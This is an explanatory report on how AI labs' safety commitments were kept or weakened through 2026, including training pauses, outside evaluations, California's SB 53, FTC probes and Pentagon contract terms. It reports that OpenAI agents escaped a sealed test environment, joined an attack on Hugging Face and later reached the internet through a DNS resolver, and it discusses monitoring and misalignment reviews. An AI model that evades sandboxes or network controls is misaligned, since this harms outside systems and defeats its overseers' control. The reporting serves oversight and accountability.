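The attorneys general mattered more than the letter or the brief because they could enforce charity law. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states have a duty to ensure that a charity's assets keep serving its stated purpose. On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general.

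OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, after both offices had negotiated conditions and agreed not to object.

| | Before | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors | The nonprofit's board controls the company directly | The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove them |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's financial share | Everything above the caps | About 26% of the shares, then worth some $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
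| Safety decisions | The nonprofit's board | A committee of the Foundation can halt a release, and on safety matters the company's directors may consider only the mission |

OpenAI therefore kept its promise about control, at least in legal form, and gave up its promise about money. The safety conditions are more precise than anything in the old structure, and state officials can enforce them. The weak point is that nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company. The attorneys general required only that, within a year, two of the Foundation's directors not also be on the company's board.

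OpenAI probably lost less by the retreat than it seemed to in May. Investors had mainly wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns, and they got them. SoftBank paid its investment in full by the end of the year. If the company's own forecasts are right, the cap OpenAI dropped was the half of its commitment more valuable to the public, because it was written for a future in which AI produces enormous wealth. In that future, an early investor with a stake worth $5 billion keeps all of it, where the old terms would have sent $4 billion to the nonprofit.

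### OpenAI's first pause

The steps that the two companies took in 2026 differ in what stopped and in whether they had promised in advance to stop it.

| When (2026) | What stopped | Stated reason | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks from late July | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | To secure and test its research systems | No clear rule |
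| From 7 August | Work on OpenAI's Astra that fell short of new security controls | Astra might have Critical cyber capability | Largely, under the Preparedness Framework |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent had reached the internet | No clear rule |
| Announced 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell below OpenAI's standard for unauthorised behaviour | No, OpenAI applied an internal standard |
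| November to January | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | To raise security and alignment first | No |

In July thousands of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a sealed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July. It then paused training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. When OpenAI publicly described the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

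Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, slightly overstated the Preparedness Framework by writing that it had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had promised sufficient safeguards during the development of such a model, so a company that already had them could have continued. The dates also suggest that the framework did not cause the two-week pause, which began in late July. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it had concluded only the night before that Astra might be at the Critical threshold.

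The framework does explain what OpenAI did next. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. OpenAI could not rule this out for Astra, so it paused all internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It did so more than three weeks before it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, which was somewhat more than the framework's wording required. OpenAI's leadership still had a choice, because the framework lets it approve or reject the safeguards that an internal advisory group recommends.

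OpenAI may be the first frontier lab to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

OpenAI said that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's revenue in the three months to June was $6.7 billion, so even the higher figure is about five hours' revenue. The lost time was more serious. Liu (2026), writing about the two-week training pause in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reported that OpenAI's revenue had grown 18% in a quarter but its operating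 loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Liu also reported that some shareholders were disappointed that OpenAI was falling behind Anthropic, which took in more than $11.5 billion in the same period.

OpenAI also planned to limit its sales by giving only a handful of partners Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, even though Fortune (2026) reported that it regarded sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. The pause itself did less immediate harm to the business. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company still expected to launch a new model soon and that the delay would affect later ones.

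Some online commenters whom Liu cited suspected that the pause was marketing, or a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly. An outsider would struggle to tell whether they were right. But OpenAI disclosed embarrassing facts along with the pause, and it slowed down when its investors were asking for speed. It may also have had a commercial reason to pause. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without one. If he is right, the threat of losing staff partly substituted for a binding rule.

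OpenAI was now stopping some of its work alone, as Anthropic had once promised to do. But that week, on 14 August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, though only after staff had accidentally left them connected to the internet. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

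### The second pause and the model OpenAI held back

The August safeguards failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access was working on an information-search test. It found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and used it to query a public chatbot. OpenAI published a technical report on 25 September, admitting a gap in its network controls. It said training would stay paused until it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system again to look for other gaps. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, said the company had stopped "all inference for our most capable models", so nobody there could run them even for research.

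This stop was much broader than OpenAI's published procedures required. The 30-minute alert rule from August covered only the activity that had set off the alert, and did not require staff to shut down every other run of the company's best models for days. Kahn was surely right to take the escape as a sign that the earlier improvements had been insufficient, but that doesn't mean the first pause was for show. Two weeks was too short to find every route out of a large computer network, and the second pause suggests that OpenAI had underestimated the job.

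OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). It announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, saying it had tightened security and barred internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting and judged for itself that it had met them. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, but they covered different work, so they did not necessarily amount to 25 days of lost progress.

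During the second pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also said it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) explained that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour. A customer would pay for an agent that does not give up when it meets an obstacle, but such an agent may also be more likely to treat a security barrier as another obstacle to get past, which is roughly what had happened eight days earlier.

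OpenAI attributed the delay to concerns that its own researchers had raised. It did not cite a threshold in the Preparedness Framework or an order from the Foundation's safety committee, which has had the power to halt a release since the restructuring. GPT-6.1 therefore missed a standard that OpenAI had set internally and could have lowered. The circumstances made lowering it unattractive. The Wall Street Journal had reported the story first, the company had just admitted a second escape, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so OpenAI went without a new flagship model for only weeks. That was a short delay, but in the spring of 2025 the company had reportedly been unwilling to give some testers even one week.

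### Anthropic's six-week delay

Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, published the second of two essays calling for slower AI development on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. The company wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei also said that Anthropic was holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

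None of Anthropic's published rules required the delay, and Amodei presented the measures as voluntary. No security incident had prompted it either, according to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. That makes it the most clearly voluntary of the five cases. OpenAI stopped after a problem or a bad test result, whereas Anthropic stopped before training a model that might have caused no trouble. But Anthropic is equally free to end the delay, and "a higher standard" of security and alignment is too vague for outsiders to measure in January.

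Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, the delay uses up almost half of it. The financial cost depends on how many customers would have switched to the new model or paid more for it. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If a late model cost it 5% of that, an invented figure, it would lose about $390 million, far more than any fine in SB 53. One reader of StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, thought the delay had become easier to bear because OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time that autumn. On that view, Anthropic gave up an advantage it had recently gained rather than falling behind.

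The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or roughly 5% to 7% of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so when pretraining starts they can use better methods and recover most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the delay's effect.

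The same group calculates that a shorter restriction aimed at research would achieve more than the six-week delay, because it would apply each time a model improves rather than only once. Anthropic has agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. If it kept doing this throughout the period when AI increasingly automates AI research, the median delay would be about two weeks for AI that can fully automate that research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all office work.

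These estimates model a process that has not happened yet, and Lifland is highly uncertain about the figures for longer waiting periods. They also don't measure progress toward Anthropic's stated aim. If six weeks of engineering prevents the theft of the model's weights, the delay will have been worth far more than three days. But the estimate is too small for the delay to count as a serious slowdown of AI as a whole. Lifland's group wants that kind of slowdown and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time for a deal with China. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

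Another LessWrong reader, Archimedes, asked whether anyone outside Anthropic could tell if the delay was real. The company might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and be moving to the later stages of training anyway, in which case it would be presenting an ordinary gap in its schedule as a sacrifice. A third reader, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to employees', might be able to check sooner if they can see the training schedule from before the decision and are free to publish what they find.

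## How outsiders check whether promises are kept

Outsiders checking an AI lab's promises depend heavily on what the lab publishes. Scorecards based on published documents show fairly well which companies disclose most, but they reveal much less about how those companies behave. A few evaluators have seen internal evidence, on terms largely set by the lab. Regulators can demand such evidence and began doing so in 2026, but the laws they rely on cover only part of what the labs have promised.

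### Turning a promise into a test

In 2023, AI companies made commitments to the White House that included a general promise to empower their "trust and safety teams". An outsider has to decide what that promise means before checking whether a company kept it. This requires choosing a single action, deciding what evidence would show that the company took it, and setting a date by which the evidence must exist.

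*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scores companies on all eight commitments. It divides the text of the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. A company earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team if it identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection earned this point.

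The researchers scored 16 companies (the original 15 plus Apple, which joined in 2024) using only documents the companies had released by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The initial disagreement rate of almost a quarter is high for a yes-or-no test, and the researchers blame much of it on the vague wording of the commitments.

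The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple came last with 4, but had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| What the companies promised | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | All 16 passed |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | All 16 passed |
| Label AI-made audio and images | Average score 92% |
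| Protect model weights | Average score 17%, with 11 companies at zero |
| Share information with the government | 2 of 16 passed |
| Help citizens understand the technology | None passed |

Some of the high scores mean little. Half the companies passed the labelling items automatically because they made no audio or image models, though the other half still averaged 84%. Every company passed the forum item because all of them belonged to the same government-run consortium, whether or not they shared anything there.

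The low scores are also ambiguous. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, so a zero on any of the others shows only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. A company might protect its weights very well and have good reason not to describe how. Wang and colleagues accept this, but note that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

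A company can also score well while behaving badly. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research in the year it dissolved its superalignment team, which reportedly never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. The point was correct under the rubric, because OpenAI published safety research and its pledge to the team was not one of the White House commitments. But a reader who saw only the 83% would not know about the dispute.

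### Scoring a promise that has changed

The White House commitments had a fixed text, but labs often rewrite their safety frameworks. In a hypothetical case, OpenAI rewrites three of its 30 promises and no longer does what the original wording required. A scorer could count the three as kept under the new text, count them as broken under the old text, or declare them void and leave them out.

| Treatment of the three rewritten promises | If OpenAI had been keeping them | If OpenAI had been failing them |
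|---|---|---|
| Kept | 25 of 30 = 83% | 28 of 30 = 93% |
| Broken | 22 of 30 = 73% | 25 of 30 = 83% |
| Void | 22 of 27 = 81% | 25 of 27 = 93% |

If OpenAI had been keeping the promises, counting them as broken would drop it from first place to joint third with Microsoft. Declaring the promises void lets a company raise its score from 83% to 93% just by withdrawing promises it was failing to keep, so it isn't a neutral choice.

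Scoring a lab's conduct against the commitments in force at the time, and listing withdrawn promises separately, would be fairer than counting every rewrite as a breach. That approach would penalise Anthropic for lengthening a testing interval that it said had been making its tests worse. With separate lists, readers could see how often a lab kept its promises and how many it withdrew.

### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

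At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February. Four more companies joined later. This promise was unusually easy to check, because outsiders only had to see whether each company had published a framework by the deadline. In 2025 METR, an evaluation nonprofit, counted 12 companies that had published one. xAI produced a draft in time for Paris and said it would release a revised version within three months, but the revision took about six.

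The signatories also promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Checking this requires a judgement about quality. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) attempts one. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, seven outside experts used public material and a survey of the companies to grade nine companies in six areas, with 37 indicators. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies answered the survey for the first time in the previous edition, so the index seems to have drawn out some information that was not public before.

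Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, the grades ran from B- for Anthropic to F for Mistral and DeepSeek. Signing the Seoul commitments is a poor guide to the quality of a company's framework. Mistral had signed them, as had Z.ai, which got a D-, the same grade as non-signatory Alibaba Cloud.

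Small differences in these grades deserve little weight. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. The index also measures how good the experts think a company's practices are, so a lab that promised very little and kept its promises could still fail.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own as their models approached certain red lines. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. Anthropic still ranked first, although it had dropped the best known of these pledges five months earlier. The ranking compares companies with one another, and most of Anthropic's rivals had promised less to begin with.

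### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Evaluators who can read a lab's internal documents can test claims that scorecards don't cover. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covered models the company had by mid-July, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October.

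Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk from its models was low. It claimed that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely given how Anthropic had trained and tested them, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from many kinds of misbehaviour. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the alignment training or the safeguards.

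That is a much less reassuring basis for the same conclusion, because it weakens as models become more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone scoring only published documents could hardly have reached that conclusion.

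The reviewers' access was still narrow. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could easily have missed anything that Anthropic had overlooked or left out. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, METR made minor changes that didn't alter its conclusions.

Anthropic has since given METR better terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff had begun to receive almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis (Akinai, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, an article on a Japanese news site). But Anthropic can still remove confidential material from METR's reports. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic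 had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but the public still has to trust METR on much of the reasoning. There is some reason to trust METR's independence, because its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, written about the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk.

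Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating without permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this pilot assessment. The companies took part voluntarily, so a lab with more to hide could have declined.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 gives some of a lab's promises legal force by requiring the lab to follow the safety framework it publishes. This duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, which the act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and the act protects some workers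 who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The act does not prevent reversals. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, and must then follow the new text. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and not violating it or lying about it.

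In February 2026, Johnston's group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had failed to meet even that standard when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with High capability in cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

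OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, it had written that the safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its internal safety advisers indicated that the model lacked it. But OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

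OpenAI may have meant this all along, and a court might accept its interpretation. But the company resolved the ambiguity in its own favour, in a document it published with the product in question. If it had published its interpretation in January, the Midas Project's complaint would have been much weaker.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Whatever happens in this case, the act gives companies an incentive to write vague promises, because they can be fined for breaking a precise one but may be able to argue their way out of a vague one. An attorney general could reduce that incentive by testing an ambiguous framework in court.

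### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a false promise without an AI law because the FTC Act already bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Broadly, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choice.

A lab that advertised a safety test it had never run would clearly fit that description. A broken promise about catastrophic risk fits it less clearly, because the lab could argue that few people choose a chatbot because of such promises. If the lab had openly rewritten the promise before breaking it, customers who joined after the change would struggle to argue that the old wording had misled them.

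The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Its investigators could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew internally, a comparison that scorecards cannot make.

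*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded the testimony on 26 October, the same day Anthropic was pitching its share offering to investors. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 order about its privacy promises.

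States have similar laws. On the day of the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Florida has separately sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company ignored internal safety warnings and concealed serious risks. These cases concern harm to ordinary users more than safety frameworks, but they could force OpenAI to make internal documents public.

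### Deadlines under the White House accord

Six companies signed the voluntary White House accord the day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interpreted the accord as a decision to stay with self-regulation. The accord originally contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

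| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum in-house standards for those controls into force | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

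The dates make the accord much easier to check, since each company has until New Year's Day to hire an auditor. But hiring an auditor doesn't ensure that the audit will achieve anything. The companies choose the auditors, and their internal minimum standards are due a month after the auditor arrives, so an auditor may be measuring a company against rules that the company has just written. Financial auditors work to standards that their clients do not set. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

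The accord carries no penalty, but a company that publicly promised to hire an auditor by 31 December and never intended to do so might have made a deceptive statement under the FTC Act. Such a case would be unusual and hard to win, since the agency would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the deadlines.

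## How a red line is written into a military contract

A contract, unlike the White House accord, usually provides a remedy for a broken promise. By the end of April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all publicly opposed using AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, but their dealings with the Pentagon led to very different obligations. Anthropic wanted two prohibitions that would apply whatever the law allowed. OpenAI signed terms that mostly follow the law, and Google reportedly signed a statement of what its system "should not" do.

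### The "any lawful use" clause

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements for prototype AI tools with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting". The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit.

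Six months later the Pentagon changed its requirements for such contracts. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services in the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a memo dated 9 January. He also told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The second order matters because a model can refuse a request that the contract allows.

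Defense One (2026) explained that under the new clause, a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the Pentagon applies to any use of force. That standard rules out less than it may seem to, because few statutes limit which weapons the military may use. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an essay by a former CIA lawyer, notes that Congress has banned chemical and biological weapons and has sometimes restricted mines, but none of these laws concerns AI.

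National security law also has few court rulings, so many actions are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal. A customer does not breach a lawful-purpose clause by doing something that is only arguably illegal. One of the lawyer's examples is a fleet of drones stationed around the world, with orders to attack a country's leader whenever the software decides that doing so would serve American interests. The lawyer thinks this should be illegal, but believes the Pentagon would have a respectable argument that it is legal. Courts might never settle the point, because it is unclear who could sue before an attack.

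Civilian agencies may follow. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, has drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a vendor's policies.

### Three versions of the same red lines

On 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) named two uses that Anthropic would not allow, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that some mass domestic surveillance is currently legal but wanted it excluded anyway, because he thought the law had not caught up with AI. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets, and he objected to them mainly because current models are too unreliable. He wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence,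 and said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make them more reliable.

Neither exception depended on what the law permits, so both were incompatible with Hegseth's memo. Their wording was somewhat imprecise, since Amodei's statement doesn't define "mass", and "fully" means the exception doesn't cover any weapon that still involves a person. The Pentagon rejected both exceptions and the next day moved to exclude Anthropic from defence work.

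Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the two red lines that Anthropic had defended and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract extract on the same page lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", then adds limits that refer to existing rules. The Pentagon may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It must obey the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and several intelligence laws. It may not carry out "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities".

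OpenAI strengthened the surveillance terms on 2 March, after a user boycott and an open letter signed by hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), an analysis by a specialist in government procurement law, reports that Sam Altman had by then admitted that the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new text opens with "consistent with applicable laws" and bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also accepts that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI adds that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, will not use its services without a new agreement, but the contract language OpenAI quotes does not include that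 assurance.

Google amended its existing contract on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The wording is known only through a report by The Information, which Reuters could not verify. Under the reported terms, the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, a category that covers choosing targets, unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". They also give Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and require it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

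In a contract, "should" normally expresses a recommendation, while "shall" creates a duty. The phrase about human oversight weakens the sentence further because, read literally, it permits mass surveillance as long as somebody supervises it. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the consensus against both uses, but repeated the qualification about human oversight (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

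xAI seems to have asked for least. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that xAI and Google had accepted "all lawful use" for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff, and had even removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI accepted the clause there too, but supplied ChatGPT with its ordinary safeguards. xAI then reached a deal for classified systems in February.

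By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed only that the terms allowed "lawful operational use". She asked whether all eight companies had the same wording, and whether any had received narrower terms that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic.

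| | Anthropic's exceptions, as proposed | OpenAI's terms, with the March additions | Google's terms, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes on a duty | The Pentagon | The Pentagon, but on weapons only where other rules already require human control | Mainly Google, which must adjust its filters |
| Words that narrow the limit | "Mass", "fully" | "Intentionally", "consistent with applicable laws" | "Should", "appropriate" |
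| Law cited | None | The Fourth Amendment, intelligence and policing laws, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | None reported |
| Who can check | Anthropic, if it can see how the military uses Claude | OpenAI, through its own cloud and filters | Nobody outside government, as far as is known |
| Remedy | Anthropic would reportedly have kept the power to enforce the limits | OpenAI may end the contract | None reported |

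### Which law, and as of when

If a contract defines its limits by reference to the law, loosening the law can also loosen the contract. OpenAI says its agreement refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not widen what the Pentagon may do. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law on the day of signing.

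Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published wording does not fix the law as of a certain date. Lawyers use a freezing clause to do that, and OpenAI's extract contains none. Without one, courts read "lawful" as lawful at the time of the act. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court read savings banks' contractual duty to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations as a duty to obey new laws as they arrived.

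Some of the cited case law fits OpenAI's situation poorly. In a 1911 case, for example, the Supreme Court refused to enforce a couple's lifetime railway passes after Congress had banned free travel. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a new law or policy will permit more uses of its product. Nothing in the 1911 case prevents the Pentagon from promising to use a product more narrowly than the law allows, and in *Winstar* the Court held the government liable for breaking its promises to the banks. OpenAI's main difficulty is that the extract contains no clear promise of narrower use.

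OpenAI's best argument that the contract freezes the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is that the extract gives the date of the directive, 25 January 2023. But that date appears only in a sentence about testing and verification. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy", which the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI has not released the whole agreement, as The Intercept (2026) complained in March, so a clause freezing the policy could exist elsewhere in it. It would be odd, though, for OpenAI to publish weaker language and hold back the clause that proved its point.

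On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a summary of the order by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### What a lab can do about a breach

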